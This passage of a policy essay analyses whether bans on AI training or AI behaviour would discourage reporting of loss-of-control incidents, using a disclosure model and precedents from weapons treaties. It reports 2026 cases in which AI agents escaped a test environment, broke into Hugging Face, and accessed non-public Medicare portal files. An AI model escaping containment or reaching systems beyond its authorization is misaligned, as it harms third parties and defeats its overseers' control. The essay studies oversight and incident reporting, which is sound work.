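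Arlen's argument applies to governments more easily than Kaplow and Shavell's, because it requires only that knowledge of a violation can leak and that a leak is damaging, not a court or a credible promise. A foreign minister who has never asked about a secret program can deny it sincerely, so a ban may give leaders a reason not to ask. Shevardnadze's incomplete knowledge of the Soviet program fits this explanation, but ordinary military secrecy explains it just as well.

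## Whether a ban on AI activities would discourage disclosure

No treaty bans states or companies from training powerful AI systems, so a developer that loses control of one can admit it without confessing to a treaty breach. Three incidents in 2026 give some idea of how companies behave in that situation. Each was a loss-of-control event, meaning that an AI system did something its operators had not authorized and they failed to prevent it or stop it immediately. At least two involved agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers.

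### Three incidents without a ban

In July 2026, models that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the intrusion to 10–13 July. Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary, and it added details on 28 and 29 July.

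OpenAI therefore went public about a day after it understood what had happened, but it had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the tests. OpenAI also had little chance of keeping the July intrusion quiet, because Hugging Face, the victim, had already announced it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

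The second incident happened on 18 June (19 June in Australia), when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on a government portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails that an Australian minister released on 23 November, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the event by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, about four weeks later, on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that this was 84 days after the event. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September.

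In the third case, Google's AI model Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report mainly about the Medicare case. The press had reported the Gemini incident by late September, about four months later.

### Why the companies and the government were slow

OpenAI says it delayed reporting the Medicare incident so that it could finish investigating and give the Australian agencies a detailed account, and it now thinks it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehavior by its models, along with six reports, none of which appears to cover the Medicare incident. Tom's Hardware suggests that the omission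 was by design, because the framework puts cases that affect outsiders on what OpenAI calls a "Slow Track".

OpenAI also had some control over what outsiders examined. It asked two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze only the part of the Hugging Face intrusion that took place on 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period left out the warning signs of May and June. OpenAI described those signs in its own report, but it didn't ask the independent investigators to judge how it had handled them.

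These cases mostly show how companies behave, but the Australian government was slow too. Services Australia did not open OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Information Age reports that officials worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. Australia was the victim and had no wrongdoing to disclose, but its officials still wanted to control when the public found out.

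Disclosure was risky for OpenAI even without a treaty. Albanese called the way it had notified the agency "unacceptable", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, and his government sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offense. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about Hugging Face, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Breaking into computers is a crime in most countries, so OpenAI was already taking a legal risk by disclosing. A ban would have added the risk of admitting that the model itself was illegal.

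The Medicare case best illustrates what that further risk might do. Services Australia apparently had not noticed the intrusion, so OpenAI could probably have said nothing. OpenAI knew about it only because the Hugging Face incident had led the company to search the records of billions of earlier agent runs. If each event it found could have proved a serious treaty breach, OpenAI, like the firms in Arlen's argument, would have had a strong reason not to search.

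### What an activity ban would forbid

An activity ban forbids people or states from doing something, such as training a certain kind of AI system. An early draft of such a ban, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, published a much fuller text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It aims to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people know how to do it safely.

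Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit training according to what the finished system can do. Nobody can predict that with confidence, so they limit the amount of computation instead. They count it in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training:

| Training run | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Free of oversight |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Advance report, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
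| More than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden, apart from exceptions the coalition authorizes |
| Further training of models older than the agreement | Forbidden above 10²³ operations |

The upper limit is strict enough to have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. But people could keep using models that already existed when the agreement took effect, including many whose training had exceeded the limit.

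A loss-of-control event would therefore not prove a breach by itself. An old model in lawful use could break into somebody's computers, just as anthrax could have leaked from a lawful vaccine laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Investigators would have to find out where the system came from and how much additional training it had received.

The Hugging Face intrusion shows how this would work. OpenAI attributes it mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its leading models, and says it began training the research model in May or June 2026. Such a model would almost certainly have exceeded the agreement's limits. If the agreement had been in force, OpenAI could hardly have given an honest account of the intrusion without admitting to an illegal training run. If the only model involved had been older than the agreement, OpenAI could have reported the same intrusion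 without admitting a breach.

### False suspicion

An activity ban could also silence developers who have obeyed it, if they fear being wrongly accused. The earlier model of disclosure illustrates how easily this could happen. With its invented values for moderate blame, a lawful laboratory gains 7 from silence and loses 11, so it reports an accident. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that others will wrongly conclude that the laboratory broke the ban, whether it reports the accident or someone else discovers it. The gain from silence then rises to 14, which exceeds the loss of 11, so the laboratory hides the accident even though it did not violate the ban.

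The result changes if outsiders are three times as likely to wrongly suspect a laboratory they have caught hiding an accident. The gain from silence is then only 8, and the laboratory again chooses to report.

An innocent laboratory would have better evidence under the MIRI draft than Moscow could have offered in 1979. The draft requires any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would also have a file on every large training run they had approved, which a laboratory could use to show where its system came from. The same records would make it much riskier to claim falsely that a system had a lawful origin, so a state with a secret program could not count on an equivalent of the vaccine explanation.

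### The price of admitting a forbidden training run

Under the MIRI draft, a breach could have far worse consequences for the violator than under the Biological Weapons Convention. Any AI development that exceeds the limits without permission counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, could respond to a violation by increasing monitoring, making the violator give up hardware or calling for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb the facilities involved.

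This threat could make honesty either more or less attractive. A government that discovers a forbidden training run on its territory must report and halt it, and the draft requires attacks to stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has ceased. A state that promptly reports and halts a run would therefore remove the main justification for an attack. If a rival discovered the run first, the state might have no time to explain. The state thus has a reason to confess early, and Soviet leaders had no comparable reason in 1979.

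However, Scher and colleagues do not promise lighter treatment to a state that reports its own violation. The Council has the same list of responses to every violation. The draft does require each country to set up a secure channel for researchers who accidentally make a forbidden discovery, but it doesn't say that researchers who use it will escape punishment.

A report would also go straight to a rival. The agreement's technical staff must pass everything they receive to Washington and Beijing unfiltered, because neither government would trust the other's word. If China reported an accident in a military laboratory, the United States would learn what the laboratory was doing and how it had failed, which is the kind of military risk Coe and Vaynman describe.

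The draft repeats one weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention. Inspectors can visit a suspected site on short notice only if the Executive Council agrees by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own laboratory. The Soviet Union's veto in the Security Council gave it similar protection. Unlike in 1979, each country would have inspectors inside the other's declared facilities, and the draft commits every member not to hide its activities from satellites and other national means of surveillance.

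A ban with weaker enforcement would change what a state risks by confessing. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement between China and the NATO countries in which no member can shut down another's AI chips. He argues that states would comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputations. A state that confessed would be certain to suffer that damage, though it might suffer less than if others had caught it lying.

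Finke's proposal for ending such a ban suggests another reason to hide accidents. He recommends that, after a fixed period, a new organization decide what conditions would make further AI development safe. He expects companies with money at stake to work hard to satisfy any such condition, whatever its purpose. One way to make AI look safe would be to hide accidents, including those involving legal systems. Companies that wanted the ban to end could therefore have a motive for concealment even if they had always obeyed the ban.

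### Behavior bans

A behavior ban forbids certain actions by an AI system, such as copying itself without authorization, whatever its developers intended. At a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), Chinese and Western scientists proposed several "red lines" for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026 and gave self-replication as an example.

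If a treaty forbade unauthorized self-replication, an AI system that copied itself would prove the breach. The developer could not offer a lawful explanation, because the rule would not depend on where the system came from or what the developer had wanted. In the model, both disclosure and discovery would then be certain to expose the violation, so q and r both equal 1. The condition for disclosure becomes

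(A + V)(1 − p) < pL + M.

The penalty for the violation (V) now has the same effect as extra blame for the accident (A). With the same invented values as before, a laboratory that would otherwise report stays silent once V exceeds about 5.7, little more than half of A. A lawful laboratory would still be willing to report under an activity ban with a far higher penalty, as long as it did not fear false suspicion.

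A strict behavior ban is therefore more likely than an activity ban to discourage honest developers from reporting. Other governments might respond mildly to an event that nobody intended, since it would not show that the developer was cheating. But the developer would have to trust them to do so, and even a mild penalty could be enough to deter it from reporting.

It is also less clear how a behavior ban would prevent accidents. A developer can obey a limit on computation by counting operations and stopping in time. It can't be sure of obeying a rule about what its system will do, for the same reason that Scher and colleagues could not base their limit on capabilities. Most developers already want to avoid losing control of their systems. A penalty might make them more careful, but it would not remove the risk as stopping the work would.

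The Beijing statement creates a further problem because it concerns what a system is *able* to do, so a system could cross the line before it had ever copied itself. If a laboratory tested for this ability and found it, the results would be evidence of the laboratory's own violation. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during tests of this kind, which the company ran with reduced safeguards to learn how well the models could hack. A rule about abilities would give developers a reason to run fewer or easier tests. Governments could avoid this by exempting tests or by banning only the release of systems that fail them.

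A ban that applied only above a threshold of harm would give developers a reason to understate the damage, even when they disclosed an accident. The Beijing scientists' red line on hacking covers systems that can carry out attacks by themselves and cause serious financial losses or similar harm. A developer in OpenAI's position could report an intrusion but argue that the damage was too small to count. Soviet officials also understated the damage when they first spoke of only a few cases of anthrax.

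### A duty to prevent and report

Governments could instead require developers to take reasonable precautions against loss of control and to report promptly when it happens anyway. A loss of control would then raise the question of whether the precautions had been good enough, but it would not prove a breach, whereas failing to report it would be one. A rule that required developers to prevent every loss of control, however careful they had been, would amount to a behavior ban.

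In the model, a penalty for failing to report adds to the loss from being caught in a lie (L). A laboratory with a lawful program that faces heavy blame gains 21 from silence and loses 11, so it hides its accidents. An extra penalty of 40 for failing to report raises that loss to 23, so the laboratory reports. The same penalty would not make a laboratory with an illegal program report, because it gains 67 from silence even when blame is moderate. The penalty would have to exceed about 187, nearly twice the loss from exposing the violation itself.

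A duty to report therefore works best for activities that remain legal. The MIRI draft bans certain training runs and also imposes a duty to report them, so the duty falls on those with the most to lose by reporting.

A ban's effect on disclosure would also depend heavily on which events developers had to report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's AI safety law covers loss of control of an advanced model only if it causes death or injury. That clause would not have covered an event like the Medicare intrusion, in which an agent read files on a statistics portal without causing either.

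| Rule | Does an event prove a breach? | Who gains a reason to stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Activity ban | Only if the system came from forbidden work | Those doing forbidden work, and others who fear false suspicion |
| Behavior ban | Yes, even if nobody intended the event | Any developer whose system crosses the line |
| Duty to prevent and report | No, but it may point to carelessness | Developers who neglected their precautions |

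### State laboratories and private developers

A state laboratory and a company would probably differ more in their chance of being discovered than in the rules they face. A company's employees can talk to reporters, and prosecutors can demand its documents. A military laboratory can confine its work to people with security clearance and punish those who talk.

Some kinds of accident are also harder to hide than others. An AI system that gets into other people's computers may leave traces there, much as fallout from Chernobyl set off an alarm in Sweden. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, though Services Australia apparently did not notice its own. If a system escapes control only inside a closed military network, outsiders have nothing to detect.

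Suppose that the state laboratory and the company are both breaking an activity ban, with moderate blame and the other values unchanged. With the usual 30 percent chance of discovery, the state laboratory hides its accident. If outsiders have an 80 percent chance of discovering an accident at the company, the company gains only 12 and loses 21, so it reports. But if a proven violation would put the company out of business, raising V from 100 to 300, it gains 32 from silence and hides the accident.

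A government would also find it easier to report a company's violation than its own. It could present the report as proof that it enforces the ban, although the MIRI draft makes governments responsible for preventing violations by anyone on their territory. A government might even blame a company for an accident in a state program, admitting the accident and the breach but hiding who had ordered the work. Moscow never tried this kind of partial admission over Sverdlovsk.

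A government can report a company's accident only if it learns of the accident. The MIRI draft also requires each country to punish forbidden research severely enough to deter it, which would give a company's managers the same reason to deceive their government that the managers of Compound 19 had.

The draft mainly addresses concealment by helping individuals come forward. Members must protect whistleblowers from retaliation, offer them asylum and treat any contract that would silence them as void. Whistleblowers may report violations and other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction, so they might be able to report some accidents in legal work. Scher and colleagues expect that people in a secret project may fear what they are building. They considered financial rewards for whistleblowers but noted that these might look like paying citizens to betray their countries.

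Whistleblowers help only if they are likely to come forward soon, though, and Pasechnik defected more than ten years after the leak at Sverdlovsk.

### Fewer accidents and fewer reports

The main reply to the worry about disclosure is that a ban would prevent many accidents from happening at all. The figures in this table are illustrative and do not estimate the effect of any real ban:

| | No ban | A ban that reduces the activity | A ban that everyone ignores |
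|---|---|---|---|
| Events a year | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Share disclosed | 60 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Known events | 6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Hidden events | 4 | 1.8 | 9 |

In the second column, the ban makes developers much more secretive, but the number of hidden events still falls by more than half. If only 10 percent of events become known, a ban reduces the number of hidden events as long as it cuts the total by about 56 percent or more, to below about 4.4 a year. Even if developers stopped disclosing anything, there would be fewer hidden events than before as long as the total fell below four a year.

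Hidden events may do more harm than known ones, because the victims don't know to protect themselves. If each hidden event does twice as much harm as a known one, a ban still cuts the total from 14 units a year to 3.8. But the events that remain under a ban might be unusually dangerous, since they would come from people who were willing to defy it and could not openly ask for help. The ban would still reduce total harm unless each hidden event under it did nearly eight times as much harm as a known event without a ban.

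That is a large factor, but not an absurd one for a technology that some people think could kill everyone. MIRI wants a ban in order to prevent one catastrophe, and the number of smaller accidents matters to its case mainly because they can serve as warnings.

The ban in the second column provides far fewer warnings, with known events falling from six a year to one every five years. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI wrote a 37-page report and tightened its safeguards, and METR and Redwood wrote a 91-page analysis. Researchers would rarely have anything comparable to study under the ban. That would seriously hurt MIRI's own plan, which would keep the ban in place, potentially for decades, until researchers have learned to make advanced AI safe.

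The loss would be smaller if people kept using older models legally, as the MIRI draft allows. Suppose these models caused three more events a year and developers disclosed 60 percent of them. The total would then be two known events a year and three hidden ones. That is fewer known events than without a ban, but enough to learn something from. The lessons might not carry over to more powerful systems, though, because people could openly study only the older models.

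### Who would still be having accidents

Disclosure can fall from 60 to 10 percent without anyone becoming more secretive. Suppose that, before the ban, companies have eight of the ten events and disclose 5.8 of them on average, while state laboratories have the other two and disclose 0.2. If the companies obey the ban and the state laboratories ignore it, the result matches the second column of the table. The share of events disclosed falls because the more open developers no longer have accidents.

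In that case the ban has deprived the world of some information without causing any concealment. This is plausible because developers who publish their accidents are easier to watch, so they would find it harder to break a ban.

A ban could increase concealment most by turning relatively open work into secret state work. A government that signed a ban but feared falling behind might bring a company's researchers into a classified program. If five of the companies' eight events moved to state laboratories, there would be seven events a year, and only 0.7 would become known. Hidden events would rise from 4 to 6.3, even though the total number of accidents had fallen.

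The Soviet Union is the obvious example of a state that ignored a ban. Its biological weapons program grew after it signed the treaty, so the treaty prevented no accidents there and gave officials one more reason to hide those that happened. But the third column of the table exaggerates this harm because it is based on the assumption that people disclosed most accidents before the ban. Moscow had already hidden the explosion at Kyshtym and the smallpox outbreak at Aralsk when it had no treaty breach to conceal, so there was little openness for the treaty to reduce.

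This makes the Soviet case a poor guide to what a ban would do to OpenAI or Google. Companies that now disclose some of their accidents, even slowly, are much more open than the Soviet Union was, so a ban could reduce their disclosure by more.

### Whether states could ignore an AI ban

AI training may be harder to hide than germ production. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100 chips or equivalent, because of their size and electricity use. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, which helps inspectors track new ones. Someone with 16 H100s, the most that the draft allows outside monitored facilities, would need about two years to reach the forbidden level of computation. The Biological Weapons Convention set no comparable measurable limit.

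Such a ban would be more likely to reduce the dangerous activity, and the optimistic figures in the table depend on that reduction. Scher and colleagues are less confident about smaller projects. They think that groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on new kinds of AI unnoticed.

Better methods could also make small projects more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the draft's threshold for any oversight. They therefore also want to ban some AI research, which is harder to monitor than chips.

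Inspectors who found an illegal data center would know that its owners had broken the ban, but not whether an accident had happened there. To learn whether an AI system had escaped control, and whether it had reached other computers, they would still need logs, which the owners could have deleted, or the help of someone who had worked there.

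## Reporting an accident without confessing a crime

The owners of a forbidden AI project are more likely to report an escaped system if the rules make reporting less damaging to them. Governments have tried several such rules with other dangerous technologies, but none of these precedents quite matches Sverdlovsk, where the accident happened inside a program that a treaty banned.

### Warnings between nuclear rivals

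Eight years before Sverdlovsk, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other about some nuclear accidents. The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971) requires each side to immediately report any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The weapon's owner must also try to make it harmless. Urgent messages go over the hotline between the two capitals. Each side can choose whether to report other unexplained nuclear incidents.

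A country that gave a warning under this agreement would be embarrassed, but it would not be admitting a breach, because both countries held nuclear weapons lawfully and openly. Staying silent would be very dangerous for it, since the other country might mistake the accident for an attack. In the disclosure model, V, the damage from an exposed violation, is therefore zero, and M, the harm done by silence, is enormous. Silence about Sverdlovsk endangered residents but not the Soviet state, so Soviet leaders had much less to fear from it.

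There is little public record of how the 1971 agreement has worked. In October 1986 an explosion in a missile tube crippled the Soviet submarine K-219 near Bermuda. The Soviet government told the United States within about a day, and Gorbachev assured Reagan that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. It is not clear whether Soviet officials were acting under the agreement, and American forces would probably have noticed the damaged submarine anyway.

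The two governments kept adding to the arrangement. The *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) created standing offices to exchange messages. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988) dealt with test launches of long-range missiles. Earlier agreements had covered only some of these launches.

### Accidents that cross a border

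Governments adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. It took effect a month later and has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and any country the accident may physically affect. The state must then supply what it knows about the cause, the size of the release and the weather. It may give this information in confidence.

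The duty applies only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could affect another country's safety. The explosion at Kyshtym, whose fallout stayed mainly inside the Soviet Union, would probably not have qualified. Under Article 3, states "may" notify others of any other nuclear accident. The list of covered facilities and activities does not mention nuclear weapons, but the five recognized nuclear powers declared that they were ready to notify the agency voluntarily. When Egypt ratified the convention, it said that it interpreted the convention's scope in light of those declarations, according to the IAEA.

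*Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb 2019) reports that after the 2019 explosion at Nyonoksa, the IAEA contacted Moscow, which replied that the convention did not apply. Russia's emergencies ministry said the facility was not for peaceful uses of nuclear energy and radiation in the region was normal.

The argument about peaceful use is weak if the weapon contained a reactor, as American officials believed. The convention covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located" and makes no exception for military ones. A power source that used only radioactive isotopes would be harder to fit under the convention, which lists isotopes for civilian purposes and for spacecraft. The claim that radiation was normal is a better defense, because a release too small to matter abroad creates no duty to report. But other governments had to take Russia's word for the readings, and several of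 the Russian stations that could have been used to check them had stopped sending data.

It is unclear whether any state has formally invoked the duty to notify. *Nuclear watchdog slams Japan reaction to Fukushima* reports that experts who visited Japan for the IAEA after the 2011 accident found that Tokyo had never implemented an agency convention on nuclear emergencies. The article describes rules for cooperation with states that may need help, which fits a companion convention on assistance better than the one on notification. The notification convention sets no penalty for failing to notify. States can take a dispute about it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any state may opt out of both when it joins.

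### A chance to declare old weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does not penalize a state for having owned chemical weapons before it joined. A new member has 30 days to declare what weapons it has and where they are, along with any production plants it has owned since 1946. It must then destroy the weapons while international inspectors watch.

Eight states declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the United States destroyed the last of these stocks in July 2023. One of the eight was India, which had promised Pakistan in 1992 never to make or acquire chemical weapons but declared about 1,000 tonnes of them in 1997. India destroyed them, and the other members did not punish it. Its declaration contradicted its earlier public position, as an honest declaration would have contradicted Moscow's in 1990, but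 the treaty gave India a respectable occasion to make one.

Other states used the declarations to deceive. Libya joined in 2004 and declared a stockpile, but after Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011 the new government found and declared more. Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes and declared about 1,300 tonnes. International inspectors kept finding gaps in its account, and UN investigators later blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack in 2017.

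A ban on AI training could begin with a similar declaration of existing models and large training runs. This would protect honest developers, who could later show that an escaped system was on the list. It would not protect a state that started forbidden work afterwards, and it could make a dishonest state more secretive, as the false Soviet declaration of 1975 may have done.

### South Korea's undeclared experiments

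In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state research institute had enriched uranium with lasers four years earlier. South Korea had agreed to report all such work but had not done so. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), the scientists had made only 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, but some of it was enriched to 77 percent, far above the level ordinary power reactors use. South Korea also admitted that other scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982.

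South Korea's case is the closest precedent for lenient treatment of a state that reports its own breach. In November 2004 the IAEA's Board of Governors called the country's failure to report its experiments a matter of "serious concern". It also noted that the quantities of nuclear material were not significant, that nothing suggested the experiments had continued, and that South Korea had cooperated (IAEA, 2004). The Board did not refer the case to the UN Security Council.

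South Korea's disclosure was less voluntary than it first appears. Inspectors had found traces of plutonium at a reactor site in Seoul in 1997. The agency raised the matter in 1999, but South Korea did not acknowledge any experiment until March 2004, after a second set of samples had confirmed the first. It also refused two requests to visit the laser center, in 2002 and 2003. When it later let inspectors in, it did not allow them to take samples and still maintained that the laser program had used no nuclear material.

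South Korea admitted the laser experiments when it submitted the first declaration required under its additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The government said it had discovered the experiments only that June. The declaration was incomplete. Inspectors themselves uncovered some of the work on turning uranium into metal, and South Korea disclosed an enrichment experiment from around 1980 only after the agency asked about it.

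The threat of discovery was therefore much of the reason South Korea reported. The government could hope for leniency, but no rule promised it. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that the government had lobbied hard to avoid referral to the Security Council, and that the affair had embarrassed it by putting it on the same list as Iran and North Korea.

### Pilots who report their mistakes

American aviation gives people who report mistakes a clearer promise of protection. Since 1976, NASA has collected reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The FAA, which regulates aviation, pays for the program. It had started its own in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA can't suspend licenses, and it removes names before sharing what it learns.

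A pilot who files a report with NASA within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The violation must have been unintentional, and the pilot must not have committed another in the past five years. The FAA can still record the violation. NASA has received about two million reports.

The protection excludes accidents and crimes. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to accident investigators, and the FAA may use both against the person who filed them. The scheme is therefore a good model for learning about near misses, but it would not have protected the managers of Compound 19. It also serves a legal industry, where most people who report have broken a minor rule by mistake.

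### What AI laws require

Existing AI laws also require incident reports for work that remains legal. Sidhu and colleagues compare the main ones. California's law, SB 53, covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". One of them does not require any injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's RAISE Act originally applied only to incidents linked to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, but its final version uses California's definition.

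| Law | What developers must report | To whom, and how soon | Protection for those who report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The state emergency services office within 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone may soon die or be badly hurt | Safety staff are safe from retaliation; incident reports are exempt from public-records requests |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same incidents as in California | The state, within 72 hours | No whistleblower rules of its own |
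| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Deaths, serious harm, serious disruption of infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | National regulators, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | EU whistleblower rules; regulators consider self-reporting when they set fines |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | EU whistleblower rules |

According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026), the EU's incident-reporting duty for high-risk AI systems has applied since August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028. For general-purpose models, the paper identifies a voluntary code of practice as the most detailed EU guide to incident reporting. The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where a model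 copies itself out of its developer's control.

None of these laws promises a developer a lighter penalty for a prompt and full report. The EU comes closest, because national regulators must consider whether a company reported its own violation. California protects employees from their employer, but it gives developers no protection from the state. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for failing to report, which is a small sum for the companies concerned.

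The laws also do not cover many near misses. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, cite a comparison of the Californian and European laws that found no duty to report near misses. They also note that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action during ten test runs. Events like these can reveal a weakness before anyone dies from it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30 percent of 24 countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

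California's law would also work poorly alongside a strict ban on training. According to Schwab and colleagues, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit in the MIRI draft. The ban would normally make any new model that large illegal, so the reporting duty would apply mainly to older models and to developers who would be confessing a breach by reporting.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

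On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a broader dialogue with China. Axios described the plans in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments were to hold their next exchange by November. China's statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

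By early October neither government had announced using the AI channel. Early accounts of it describe a way to communicate and further talks, but no list of incidents that would require a call. The 1971 agreement did name the incidents that each side had to report, and the existing hotline carried the messages.

### Four ways to lower the price

In the earlier example of an illegal program with moderate blame, the state loses 100 by reporting and 44 by staying silent, so it stays silent. The table shows how much each of three rules would have to change one term for the state to report. Inspection and whistleblowers raise p, the chance that outsiders discover a hidden accident, so the table gives results for two values of p.

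| Rule | Term it changes | Change needed if p is 30 percent | Change needed if p is 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate the body that receives reports from the one that judges breaches | q, the chance that reporting exposes the violation | From 90 percent to below 34 percent | From 90 percent to below 73 percent |
| Protect prompt reports | V, the cost of the violation, for those who report | A cut of about 62 percent | A cut of about 19 percent |
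| Penalize concealment more than the event | L, the added cost of being caught in a lie | From 20 to more than 207 | From 20 to more than 48 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them. Each rule can be far weaker and still work when outsiders are likely to discover the accident anyway.

A separate body could receive the reports, as NASA does in aviation. It could ask how a system escaped, which safeguards failed and which computers it reached, without asking how much computation went into training it. This would help most when the details of the accident do not reveal where the system came from. If the system was obviously more capable than any legal model, the report would still reveal the breach.

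The MIRI draft instead sends every report to Washington and Beijing. For an independent body to take reports in confidence, those governments would have to let it keep secrets from them, including about forbidden work that might still be going on. The body would also attract spies. Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts, and the feedback included warnings that incident reports could leak sensitive data and that attackers could target the reporting system.

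Governments could also promise not to use a prompt and complete report as evidence, while remaining free to stop the forbidden work and to prove the violation in other ways. As in Kaplow and Shavell's model, the promise would have to cover the violation as well as the accident.

But a state whose violation is exposed may lose the banned program as well as being punished. The Soviet military wanted to keep its biological weapons program, and other governments could not have promised to let it continue without giving up the ban. Suppose that losing the program accounts for 60 of the 100 points in the example. Even if other governments waive every punishment for both the accident and the violation, reporting still leaves the state 54 points worse off, so it stays silent.

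A heavy penalty for concealment avoids this problem because it makes silence worse for the state instead of making confession better. But the state faces the penalty only if somebody discovers the accident, so the penalty has to be very large when discovery is unlikely. The 1986 convention has no penalty for silence, and great powers are unlikely to accept a large one.

Inspections and whistleblowers depend less on the state's goodwill. South Korea refused to admit its plutonium experiment when inspectors had one set of suspicious samples, but admitted it after they had a second. For AI, the equivalent evidence would be records of what a system did. EU law requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short to catch a slowly prepared attack. A legal duty to keep logs would also weaken the incentive Arlen identified for organizations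 to avoid recording evidence against themselves.

People outside the developer can also help uncover problems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends protecting whistleblowers and giving safe harbors to outside researchers who test AI models. These safe harbors protect the researchers but not the company that may have caused a problem, so they make problems more likely to be found without excusing a breach.

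### Deliberate breaches presented as accidents

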